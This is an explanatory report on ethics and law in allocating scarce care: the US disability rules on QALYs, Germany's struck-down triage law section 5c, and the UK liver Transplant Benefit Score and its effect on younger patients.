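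In May 2024 HHS issued a much broader rule under Section 504. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) forbids any recipient of HHS money to use a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people an equal opportunity for care. It covers eligibility for a service and the service's provision or withdrawal, so it applies to a state programme deciding whether to cover a drug and to a hospital deciding whom to take off a ventilator. A transplant centre that ranked Deepak behind Valentina because of the 0.55 would almost certainly break the rule.

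The wording still allows a payer to weight improvements in quality of life, as in Yin's case, because those do not extend life. Families USA (2024), a consumer group, pointed this out when the rule was a draft and urged HHS to confirm that equal-value life-years would stay lawful for setting drug prices. PIPC wanted a broader ban, arguing that other measures can also devalue disabled people's lives. The clause is less clear for a patient whose disability shortens life. A score that counts expected years does not discount any of them, but it gives this patient a lower total because there are fewer.

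The rule's section on medical treatment also covers the allocation and withdrawal of care, and therefore crisis standards of care. Hospitals may not refuse treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, because they think the patient will be a burden on others, or because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less. Doctors may still predict who will survive. The section turns much of what the civil rights office negotiated state by state in 2020 into a general rule.

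Seventeen states, led by Texas, sued over the rule in September 2024. At first they also claimed that Section 504 itself was unconstitutional, but they dropped that claim in April 2025 (AJMC, *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances*, 2026). The *First Amended Complaint*, which nine states filed in January 2026, focuses on a different part of the rule, which required that disabled people receive services in the community where possible, instead of in institutions. By the summer, the federal government had joined the states in asking the judge to strike down that requirement.

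DREDF (2026) reports that the judgment of 23 September 2026 removed the community provisions nationwide and left the rest of the 2024 rule in place, including the clauses on value measures and medical treatment. The court dismissed the states' other claims without deciding them, so the states could bring them again. HHS also remains responsible for enforcing the surviving clauses, and it has just helped to remove another part of the rule.

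Republicans in Congress have tried to ban QALYs. One bill passed the House along party lines in February 2024, as Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House* reported. A leading Democrat called it a "Trojan horse" meant to undermine the Biden administration's efforts to cut drug prices. The bill, which never became law, would also have banned "similar measures" without clearly defining them.

Its successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), would extend the Medicare ban to Medicaid, children's health insurance and federal employees' plans from January 2027. It describes similar measures as those that treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's. This could be read to mean that each added year must count equally, in which case equal-value life-years would be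 lawful. But if each person's remaining life must count equally, even a plain count of life-years would be banned, because a 75-year-old has fewer years to gain than a 25-year-old. The bill applies only to coverage and payment, so it would not affect how hospitals rank patients for ventilators.

The bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced and had not advanced by June 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

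## Germany's law limiting triage to short-term survival

From December 2022, a German federal law required doctors to allocate scarce intensive care solely by each patient's predicted chance of surviving the current illness. The Federal Constitutional Court had ordered the legislature to protect disabled people in triage, but in 2025 it declared this law void because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

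### The 2021 ruling

Nine disabled people complained to the court in June 2020, according to Human Rights Watch (2022). Germany had no law on triage then, and many hospitals looked to recommendations from DIVI, the German association for intensive care and emergency medicine. DIVI recommended ranking patients by how likely they were to survive the acute illness with intensive care, and it listed other serious illnesses and frailty as signs of poor prospects. The complainants feared that doctors would treat their impairments as serious illnesses or frailty.

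In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations*, decided on 16 December 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the complaints of eight of the nine complainants. The German constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The court held that where lives are at stake and people cannot protect themselves, the legislature must actively protect them, even from doctors who do not work for the state.

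The court accepted DIVI's criterion, the chance of surviving the acute illness, because it does not depend on a judgement of what a life is worth. It objected to ranking patients by long-term survival, since people whose disability shortens their life, or is thought to, would regularly come last.

But the court found that DIVI's recommendations did not make this distinction clear enough, so a doctor might mistake a disability for an illness that lowers the chance of survival. The recommendations also referred to a frailty scale that did not take disability into account, the same problem that had led NICE to restrict its use in England. The court left the remedy to the legislature and suggested several, including legal criteria, decisions by more than one doctor, written records and better training.

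### What section 5c required

The Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Infektionsschutzgesetzes* (2022) added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act with effect from 14 December 2022. Section 5c applied only when a communicable disease had caused a shortage of intensive care and the hospital could not transfer its patients elsewhere. It then covered everyone waiting for intensive care, including patients without the disease, such as crash victims.

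Doctors could allocate treatment only by the "current and short-term probability of survival". The section barred them from considering disability, age, frailty, quality of life and medium- or long-term life expectancy. Doctors could consider other illnesses only if these were severe enough, alone or in combination, to considerably reduce the patient's short-term chance of surviving the current illness.

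Two specialists with several years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third examined the patients and the majority decided. Only one of the doctors could be involved in treating the patients. If a patient had a disability or another illness, the doctors also had to consider the opinion of someone with expertise in that patient's particular needs, by video if necessary.

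The section excluded occupied intensive care places from allocation, so doctors could not withdraw treatment from one patient to give it to another with better prospects, a practice Germans call ex-post triage. New York's plan allows this practice and would have been illegal in Germany.

In its bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Infektionsschutzgesetzes* (2022), the German government rejected the option of regulating only the procedure because lack of expertise and unconscious stereotypes could still affect which criterion doctors used. The Bundestag kept the bill's criterion and added a duty to report every triage decision to the state authorities. It also required the health ministry to commission an independent evaluation by the end of 2025.

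### Two patients and one bed

Suppose Anna, 38, and Bernd, 66, both have severe viral pneumonia, and the region has one intensive care bed left. Anna has had a severe curvature of the spine since childhood, which leaves little room for her lungs. She uses a wheelchair and needs help washing and dressing. Bernd was fit until last week, apart from mild diabetes, but his kidneys began to fail yesterday.

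| Fact | Could doctors count it under section 5c? |
|---|---|
| Anna uses a wheelchair and needs daily help | No |
| Anna would probably die younger than most people | No |
| Bernd is 28 years older | No, on the most natural reading |
| Bernd's kidneys are failing | Yes, as part of his current condition |
| Anna's lungs have little room | Only if this considerably reduces her chance of surviving this pneumonia |
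| Bernd has mild diabetes | Same test, which it would probably fail |

Both specialists estimate that Anna would have a 70% chance of survival without her spinal condition, compared with 60% for Bernd. One thinks the condition lowers her chance to 50%, a considerable reduction, so Bernd should get the bed. The other thinks it lowers her chance only to 66%, too little to count, so Anna should get it. They still disagree after hearing from a specialist in her condition, so they call in a third doctor. Giving the bed to either patient would comply with the law.

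The word "considerably" can also result in the bed going to the patient who is slightly less likely to live. Suppose Bernd's chance of survival is 68% and Anna's is 66%, reduced from 70%. If doctors considered that reduction too small, they would have to treat Anna's chance as 70%, and she would get the bed. In 100 such choices, about two more people would die. The benefit is that doctors could not decide a close case by guessing at the effect of a disability.

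The section gave no number of days for "short-term". Suppose Anna has a 75% chance of surviving two weeks but only a 55% chance of surviving 90 days, because her lungs are weak and she would take longer to come off a ventilator. Bernd's chances are 65% and 60%. Anna ranks first over two weeks, but Bernd ranks first over 90 days. The court's phrase, surviving the acute illness, suggests counting until the illness is over, which would favour Bernd here.

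The law also did not name a score, set a minimum difference in two patients' chances of survival or provide a tie-break. The government expected doctors to use current scientific evidence, and the bill let them consult professional guidelines that did not conflict with the law. Since the SOFA score is poor at ranking ventilated COVID-19 patients, much would have depended on the specialists' judgement.

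Age is the most problematic of the forbidden criteria. The section described the criteria it listed as not affecting short-term survival, but age predicted death from COVID-19 better than SOFA did in several large studies. Perhaps a doctor could have used age where it did affect the prognosis, but that is hard to reconcile with the section's opening sentence, which forbade disadvantaging anyone because of age. The combined score of age and SOFA that Hermsen and colleagues proposed would probably have been unlawful.

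### Disability as a hidden factor

Disability groups worried that disability would still influence triage through predictions of survival. This can happen when doctors predict wrongly. Several organisations told the court in 2021 that medical staff often misjudge disabled people's lives and receive little training about disability, and the German Medical Association conceded that intensive care decisions can involve "subjective elements". A doctor who has seen few patients like Anna may assume that she will do badly. Section 5c's independent examinations and outside expert were a reasonable defence against this, though an expert who shares the assumption would not correct it.

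If Anna's spine does lower her chance of survival to 50%, a doctor who predicts this accurately will still deny her the bed because of her disability. Section 5c and the court's reasoning in 2021 both allowed this. The Zentrum für Angewandte Ethik Erfurt, an ethics centre that gave evidence to the Bundestag in 2022, considered the criterion of short-term survival ethically well founded and wanted everything irrelevant to it excluded.

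The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of German disability organisations, wants to go further. In its April 2026 *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, it accepted short-term survival as the only criterion, but only for deciding who qualifies. If several patients have a real chance of surviving with intensive care, the alliance believes doctors should not compare those chances. A patient with a 50% chance of survival would then have the same claim as one with a 60% chance.

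The paper does not say how to choose between them. If doctors tossed a coin, the number of extra deaths would depend on the difference between the patients' chances of survival. If those chances were 50% and 60%, 100 coin tosses would lead to about five more deaths than always choosing the patient with the better chance. If they were 20% and 80%, the tosses would lead to 30 more. The proposal is easiest to defend for small differences, which doctors cannot measure reliably. For large differences, it would lead to many more deaths in order to prevent a kind of disadvantage that the court was willing to accept.

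### The doctors' complaint

Doctors also challenged the section. Fourteen specialists in emergency and intensive care medicine, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, filed constitutional complaints in 2023. They argued that the law violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their profession, which includes choosing how to treat patients.

The ban on ex-post triage was especially contentious. Suppose Bernd got the bed, and after ten days his chance of survival has fallen to 15%. Clara now arrives with a 70% chance, and no other bed is free. Under Section 5c, doctors could not give Bernd's bed to Clara, although doing so would save 0.55 more lives on average. They could still have stopped treatment that no longer made medical sense for Bernd himself, but with a 15% chance of survival, his treatment still made sense.

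Professor Frister, an expert at the Bundestag's 2022 hearing, supported the survival criterion but warned that the ban would leave new patients with little chance of getting a bed. Their chance depends on how quickly beds come free. In a unit with 20 beds and an average stay of ten days, two beds come free each day. If six new patients need them, the doctors can choose the two most likely to survive, but the other four get no bed that day, even if some patients already in the unit are much less likely to survive.

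Frister also pointed to lung transplants, where a score that counts the chance of success as well as urgency had cut deaths on the waiting list by more than 25%. This supports considering predicted survival when choosing among people who are waiting. It is little evidence for withdrawing treatment on that basis, because surgeons do not remove a transplanted lung to give it to another patient.

Grand-Clément and colleagues found that predictions improve after a patient has spent two days on a ventilator. This is better evidence against the ban, because section 5c required doctors to make their only comparison before ventilation began, when predictions were less accurate.

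The Behindertenrat wants to keep the ban on withdrawing treatment. Without it, a patient in intensive care could lose their place whenever someone with supposedly better short-term prospects arrived. Patients who recover slowly, including some disabled people who need a ventilator for longer, would face that risk for longest. Allowing withdrawal would save more lives if the predictions were good, but it would also give biased predictions more chances to do harm.

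### The 2025 order

The court ruled for the doctors on 23 September 2025 and published its order on 4 November. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany*, it did not accept the complaint about conscience because the doctors had described their work in general terms, not specific treatment decisions. But it found that section 5c interfered with their occupational freedom. Such interference can be lawful only if the parliament that passes the law has the power to pass it.

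In Germany, the states make the law unless the constitution gives a subject to the federation. For Section 5c, the government had relied on the federal power over measures against communicable diseases. Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a law-school case study that reprints parts of the order, explains that the court rejected this because a measure "against" a disease has to help prevent or contain it. Section 5c dealt with a consequence of the pandemic, the shortage of beds, and did not lower anyone's risk of infection. It also applied to patients whether or not they had the disease.

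No other federal power covered the section. It was not contract law, since it applied even to unconscious patients, who could not agree to a contract. A pandemic crosses state borders, but the court saw no reason the states could not write workable rules themselves. Two of the eight judges dissented from the decision to strike the section down.

The court found that the federation lacked the power to pass the law, so it did not examine the law's content. It left open whether short-term survival is a just criterion, whether the ban on ex-post triage causes too many deaths, and whether section 5c protected disabled people well enough. A state could pass the same text, and doctors could then challenge it on those grounds.

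The order made section 5c void from the beginning. It also ended the duty to evaluate the section, three months before the study had to be commissioned. The 2021 ruling still stands, so Germany must still protect disabled people in triage, but it no longer has the law that was meant to do so.

### The states' response

The Ärztekammer Bremen, a medical chamber that had opposed the ban on ex-post triage in 2022, welcomed the order in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). Two of the complainants worked in its area, in Bremerhaven. The Deutscher Behindertenrat warned in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that protection might now depend on where a patient lives. The federal and state disability commissioners (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen) called on the states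 in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) to agree on uniform rules at once.

Uniform rules matter because Germany moves intensive care patients between states when hospitals fill up. It groups the states into five regions, called cloverleaves, for these transfers. If states had different rules, a transfer could change which criteria applied to a patient and whether doctors could later give that patient's ventilator to someone else.

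In December 2025, Wahlen, a Green member of Berlin's parliament, asked the city-state's government what it planned to do (*Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, 2025). The government replied that all 16 states should have the same rules and that it would help prepare a joint draft. But the states were still discussing whether and how to act together, and the government gave no timetable. When asked which guidelines would apply in the meantime, it said only that Berlin currently had no such shortage.

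In April 2026, the Behindertenrat was still calling on the states to legislate. It wants to keep the ban on ex-post triage, have hospitals appoint advocates for disabled patients, and allow triage only after an explicit finding that the health system has collapsed. No state appears to have enacted a replacement, and it is unclear whether any has introduced a bill.

Until one does, doctors decide at their discretion within their professional duty of care, according to the law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025). Prosecutors can no longer charge a doctor for departing from section 5c. But a doctor who follows the old criterion could still face charges if the decision falls below the standard of professional care.

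## The UK liver algorithm and younger patients

Germany's section 5c allowed doctors to consider only each patient's chance of surviving the current illness. The UK's liver score covers a longer period, but only five years. That limit has put many younger patients far down the list, although a new liver could give them decades of life.

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). The new scheme ranks most adult patients nationally by their Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), the predicted number of days of life a particular liver would add within five years.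 Allen and colleagues know of no earlier scheme that offered organs based on a statistical prediction of benefit.

On its web page *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant gives two aims that can conflict: more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

### From donor to patient

The score covers livers from brain-dead donors. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to a transplant centre, which picks the patient itself. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, surgeons transplanted 4,924 livers from brain-dead donors and 1,699 from donors whose hearts had stopped, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025).

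When a liver becomes available after brain death, the process is roughly this:

1. NHSBT first offers it to "super-urgent" patients, such as people whose liver has suddenly failed.
2. If no super-urgent patient takes it, there is a 10% chance that a random draw sends it to a separate group, whose blood tests do not reflect how ill they are.
3. Otherwise, a computer finds the patients with a suitable blood group and body weight.
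4. A model called M1 predicts how many of the next 1,826 days (five years) each of them would live without a transplant.
5. A second model, M2, predicts how many of those days each would live with this liver.
6. The computer subtracts M1 from M2 and ranks the patients by the result. NHSBT offers the liver to the hospital of the top patient, then to the next if the hospital declines.

The algorithm uses 21 variables about the patient, including age, type of disease and severity, and seven about the donor, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The donor's details affect only M2, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next. It also changes with the patient's health. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* requires centres to send regular updates so that the ranking reflects recent test results.

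Surgeons can judge a liver unsuitable, so a high score does not guarantee a transplant. One patient received 34 offers. Of the 4,419 livers that reached the score-based stage outside the first COVID-19 wave, surgeons transplanted 2,389 into a patient identified by the ranking.

### Two typical patients

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, measured how much a patient's age affects the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). They calculated the TBS of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh since 2002, using the patients' real ages and blood tests and representative synthetic data for the score's other inputs. The older and younger patients were equally ill according to UKELD, the blood-test score of urgency that the UK used before 2018.

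| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Days lived without a transplant (M1) | 263 | 861 |
| Days lived with one (M2) | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| M2 minus M1 | 1,336 | 712 |
| TBS | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a set of differences is not the difference between two medians.

The typical older patient scored 624 days higher than the typical younger one. Of those days, 598 come from shorter predicted survival without a transplant and only 26 from longer predicted survival with one. Three-quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, and three-quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116. Some older patients could reach a score that would probably bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

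Survival after a transplant looks almost the same in both groups because M2 counts only the first five years. A recipient who lives 40 years gets the same score as one who dies the day after the fifth anniversary. About 85% of recipients live at least five years. If the other 15% live one year on average, the mean is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 1 = 4.4 years, or about 1,600 days. The maximum M2 score is 1,826 days, and most patients are close to it.

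Extending the example with invented numbers shows what the five-year limit leaves out. Suppose 85% of both groups are alive five years after a transplant, while without one, 20% of the younger patients and none of the older ones would be. Suppose also that younger survivors live 25 more years with a new liver or 5 without, and older survivors live 10 more years with one. After the fifth year, a transplant then adds an average of 0.85 × 25 − 0.20 × 5 = 20.25 years for the younger group and 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 years for the older group. Adding the first five years brings the totals to 22.2 and 12.2 years. The younger patient's benefit is therefore almost twice the older one's, whereas it was about half when only the first five years counted.

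Narayanan and colleagues use the TBS as their main example of a badly chosen target variable. The designers cared about life gained from a transplant, but they trained the models on survival within five years because longer follow-up was not readily available. Predicted survival after a transplant (M2) hardly varies, so the score mostly measures urgency, even though predicting that survival was the main argument for replacing the old system.

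However, there is a good reason to treat urgent patients first. M1 and M2 compare having a transplant now with never having one, but the choice for a younger patient is often between a transplant now and one later. Suppose one liver arrives today and another in a year, and that a younger patient has a 70% chance of surviving the year without a transplant and an older one 25%. Treating the older patient first leads to 1.70 transplants on average, compared with 1.25 if the younger patient is treated first.

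The argument weakens if new urgent patients keep joining the list, because a younger patient may rank below someone else each time a liver becomes available. Waiting can also make the operation riskier. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told BBC News that younger patients visibly deteriorate on the list, which jeopardises their chances, and that some die without a successful transplant.

### Deaths on the waiting list

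The best evidence for the scheme is that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years. Survival from the day of joining the list also improved, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Before the launch, Allen and colleagues had simulated allocation by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the difference between them (the TBS), using registrations that the models had not seen. They compared deaths on the list and total years lived under each rule, and the TBS came out best. Attia and colleagues report that the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients and that death rates on the list became equal across ages.

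A return to the old system could therefore lead to more deaths, mainly among older patients. But the figures compare the periods before and after the new score was introduced, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that the UK also moved from regional to national sharing at the same time. This made livers available to very ill patients in regions that had been short of them. They suspect that national sharing and a better measure of urgency explain the fall in deaths. If so, a national list ranked purely by urgency might have reduced deaths as much.

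Later results make it hard to credit the score with a lasting reduction in the share of patients who die or become too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme. Since then, it has ranged from 6% to 12% a year, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The share who received a transplant within a year has ranged from 59% to 74%, and was 61% for people who joined in 2023–24. The worse years do not show that the score stopped working, because COVID-19 disrupted part of this period and the supply of livers also changed.

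### What a longer horizon would change

Patient groups want the score to count years of survival beyond the fifth. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* (Alim, Lawendy and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the effect. The study compared survival over 16 years between 18,898 US transplant recipients and the same number of patients who had not received a liver, matched by age, sex, diagnosis, diabetes, weight and disease severity.

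| Age | Years lived with a transplant | Years lived without | Survival benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 12.57 | 7.64 | 4.93 |
| 30–49 | 12.24 | 5.81 | 6.43 |
| 50–69 | 11.11 | 4.81 | 6.30 |
| 70 or over | 6.49 | 2.82 | 3.67 |

Over 16 years, people in their thirties and forties gain about as much life from a transplant as people in their fifties and sixties. On these figures, measuring benefit over a longer period would remove most of the older group's advantage. But adults under 30 still gain less than anyone except the over-70s, because they live longest without a new liver as well as with one.

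A sixteen-year limit also affects the youngest patients most, because many recipients under 30 are still alive at the end of it and may live for decades more. A lifetime horizon might rank them first, but nobody has followed enough patients to know how long a person who receives a liver today will live.

The US figures are also rough. Alim and colleagues left out recipients who died within a year of transplant, which makes transplants look more beneficial than they are, probably most of all for older patients. Only about 10% of the patients without a transplant were followed for five years or more, so the estimates of their later survival depend on few people. The matched patients were less ill than most US recipients, with an average MELD score of about 14, compared with 22 for all recipients in the study.

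### Cancer and the 2022 revision

The TBS also disadvantaged patients with liver cancer, who are mostly older. In 2023 Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that adding cancer to a patient's data, with everything else unchanged, made the model predict longer survival without a transplant. That prediction lowers the patient's score. According to Narayanan and colleagues, for about three years patients with cancer rarely received livers through the TBS.

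The problem arose because statisticians had built separate versions of M1 for patients with and without cancer. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a November 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, reports that the original cancer version was based on 660 registrations and the other on 3,859. Cancer patients generally join the list with healthier livers, and their median bilirubin was 21 µmol/L, compared with 57 for the rest. Each version can describe its own patients tolerably well, but the two need not agree about a patient who moves from one group to the other. No single weight in either formula looks wrong, so the error was hard to see without running test patients through both.

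The choice of baseline year mattered even more. The baseline death rate in M1 depended on the year a patient joined the list. For new patients, the original score used the earliest years in the records, which were 2006 for those without cancer and 2009 for those with it. Predicted survival changed a great deal when NHSBT tried other years.

A companion results paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*, reports 14 simulations of the scheme's first full financial year, with 559 donors and 1,194 patients. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list.

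| Version of the score | Deaths, or removals as too ill | Livers for which a cancer patient ranked first | Estimated patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Newer records, earliest baseline year | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| Newer records, latest baseline year | 45 | 21% | 3,740 |
| Version the working group recommended | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The second and third rows use the same records and differ only in the baseline year. That technical choice raised the cancer patients' share from 3% to 21%.

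The working group used artificial survival curves instead of a baseline from the records. Few people stay on the list for more than two years, so the records contained hardly any deaths from which to estimate years three to five. For patients without cancer, the group took a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease and applied a published short-term death rate for his level of illness every day for five years. For patients with cancer, it used published results for people with early tumours who had seemed suitable for a transplant but never received one. Doctors found these curves more plausible, but part of a score based on patient data now comes from assumptions about how a typical patient's illness would progress.

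The group estimated that the recommended version adds about 200 fewer patient-years than the original, with practically the same number of deaths. It had rejected the original for giving cancer patients too few livers, so it was willing to give up some predicted benefit to divide livers more fairly between patient groups.

It did not do the same for age. The results paper acknowledges that the new version would send more livers to older patients. It compares the livers that patients actually received in 2018–19 with those they would have received under the simulation:

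| Age | Patients | Received a liver | Would have received one under the recommended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 96 | 49 (51%) | 37 (39%) |
| 30–39 | 109 | 42 (39%) | 41 (38%) |
| 40–49 | 171 | 65 (38%) | 53 (31%) |
| 50–59 | 409 | 183 (45%) | 169 (41%) |
| 60–69 | 379 | 208 (55%) | 240 (63%) |
| 70 or over | 15 | 5 (33%) | 12 (80%) |

In reality, adults under 30 had done nearly as well as people in their sixties, and patients in their thirties and forties had done worse. The simulation gave fewer livers to every age group under 60. NHSBT attributed this to the cancer patients, who are older. But only 16 more cancer patients received a liver (82, up from 66), compared with 39 more people aged 60 or over, so cancer is probably not the whole explanation. Part of the difference may arise because the simulation mostly follows the ranking, while real hospitals decline many offers.

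NHSBT switched to the new version on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, after discussion in its monitoring committee, it also set the variable for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the non-cancer models, although that variable had been statistically significant. Since then, being in hospital has not in itself changed the score of a patient without cancer.

The scheme had an operational fault as well as statistical ones. On 11 September 2019, while updating the kidney and pancreas schemes, NHSBT accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change affected how many patients appeared in the rankings, and NHSBT removed it eight days later.

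### What waiting-list records leave out

M1 is trained on waiting-list records, so censoring can affect its predictions. Between 2006 and 2016, UK centres generally gave livers to the patients in greatest need, so patients tended to leave the records just as their risk of death became high.

NHSBT's statisticians corrected for this with the same kind of weights that de Ferrante and colleagues used, calculated from a second model of each patient's chance of receiving a transplant. If a patient had a 75% chance of having left the list by a certain day but was still waiting, they would count as four people, representing themselves and three similar patients who had left. This weighting gave the estimates wide margins of error.

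The correction works only if the model includes whatever made surgeons choose one patient over another. If surgeons, for reasons the registry did not record, acted quickly when a young patient began to deteriorate, the data would contain too few deaths among young patients. M1 would overestimate how long they can wait. Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data and the short follow-up may make the benefit predictions inaccurate, though nobody has shown how large this error is or that it always disadvantages young patients.

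*Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (Prosepe, van Geloven and colleagues, 2026) describes three difficulties with any such score. A patient's health changes while waiting, which affects both the chance of a transplant and the chance of death. Livers become available on particular dates, so a prediction has to start from the patient's condition on that date, not on the day they joined the list. Livers also differ in quality, so survival with a transplant depends on which liver the patient receives.

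The UK models handle the third point by including donor variables, but they are weaker on the second. The statisticians measured survival from the day of registration, but NHSBT applies the models to the latest test results of patients who may have been waiting for a year. A bilirubin of 60 on joining the list may not predict the same survival as one of 60 after a year of decline.

Prosepe and colleagues take snapshots of the waiting list on many dates and measure survival time from each date. They follow the patients in each snapshot until transplant, updating the patients' statistical weights as their health changes. They also reweight transplant recipients so that the model of post-transplant survival represents everyone on the list, not only the very ill patients whom surgeons usually choose.

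A method for estimating how much patients would benefit from a liver transplant was tested on 200 artificial waiting lists of 2,500 patients each, where every patient's true benefit was known. It had less error than two simpler methods, especially in predicting how long the sickest patients would live without treatment, but some error remained. The method was then applied to 9,868 liver patients in the Eurotransplant region, of whom 3,013 had died before a transplant. Benefit generally rose with MELD score, but the patient with the highest score was not always the one who would gain most.

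Methods like this could make M1 more accurate, but they would not help younger patients much unless the target also changed. Prosepe and colleagues used a three-year horizon, compared with five years for the TBS. With perfect predictions, a three-year score would favour patients who are about to die even more strongly.

### The 2015 warning and Sarah Meredith

A patient group warned of this problem in its 2015 response to the official consultation, which Narayanan and colleagues quote: "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group added that young adults would have to compete with all other adults, and that a long wait damages a young person's career and chances of having a family. The designers kept the five-year limit when the scheme began in 2018 and again in 2022.

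At the launch, PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), told patients on the list to expect a letter explaining the new score. Sarah Meredith, who joined the list in July 2021, learned of the score by accident. She was 31 at the time of the press reports, had cystic fibrosis and needed a liver because of a rare complication. She had moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital, and told BBC News that after two years she had still not been called for a transplant.

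According to Narayanan and colleagues, the *Financial Times* investigated her case in November 2023 and found that her liver doctors knew little about the algorithm. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. No doctor could override the score, and she could not appeal against it. A national panel does hear appeals, but from patients who do not meet the criteria for joining the list.

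Meredith eventually found a website, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, where anyone could calculate a TBS. Harrison had also worked on both of the studies led by Attia. A patient could change only the age and see how the score changed, without understanding a Cox model. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. But Attia and colleagues found that some younger patients could if their disease was very severe.

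The gap in waiting times between younger and older patients also grew. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap was 156 days, according to BBC News. The phrase "four times longer" in its headline fits the growth of this gap, not the wait itself. A longer wait is a burden, even if it is not unfair in itself when a patient can safely wait longer. One patient who received a liver at 39, after more than three years, had become too ill to work by the second year. Another, who received one at 27, had planned suicide while waiting.

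NHSBT's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, defended the scheme by saying that it must prevent deaths on the waiting list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that "any adjustment to favour one particular group will inevitably disadvantage another group". This is true while livers are scarce, but it applies equally to the adjustment NHSBT had already made for cancer patients.

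Trivedi and Heaton also stress that younger patients were often born with liver disease or developed it early, while older patients more often became ill through drinking or other habits. This is a weak argument for favouring younger patients, because alcohol-related disease was the main diagnosis for only 27% of the patients in NHSBT's 2018–19 simulations. Favouring the young on grounds of blame would penalise many older people who did nothing to cause their illness. The years a young patient has to gain are a better reason to favour them, as is the fair innings argument.

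### The 2025 review

NHSBT began a formal review of the scheme, and in March British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. The following month, seven patient organisations published a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that the scheme had reduced deaths on the waiting list, but asked NHSBT to reconsider the weight given to age, consider life-years beyond the fifth year, take account of patients' quality of life while they wait, and have outside experts review the algorithm.

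Counting quality of life while waiting would probably help younger patients, because they spend longer in poor health. Suppose both typical patients have a quality weight of 0.4 without a transplant and 0.85 with one. Over five years, the older patient gains 1,599 × 0.85 − 263 × 0.4 = 1,254 quality-adjusted days, and the younger gains 1,573 × 0.85 − 861 × 0.4 = 993. The older patient still ranks higher, but their lead shrinks from 624 days to 261.

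A full quality adjustment would also share the QALY's problem of giving fewer points to patients who would still be disabled after the transplant. NHSBT could avoid this by counting only symptoms that a new liver relieves, such as constant itching or repeated infections of the bile ducts, but it would still need a reliable way to measure them. The review's draft report said validated tools were lacking, and PSC Support agreed.

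NHSBT presented draft recommendations to patients on 23 September 2025, in webinars that PSC Support advertised. Six days later, the charity published its response to the draft, PSC Support's *NLOS*, which describes the main proposals:

- A score based on need, using quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD.
- No use of age as an unadjusted variable.
- An appeals process for patients who think their priority is wrong.
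- A public tool for calculating scores.
- Standard extra points for certain diagnoses, with cancer and the separate 10% group in the same system as everyone else.

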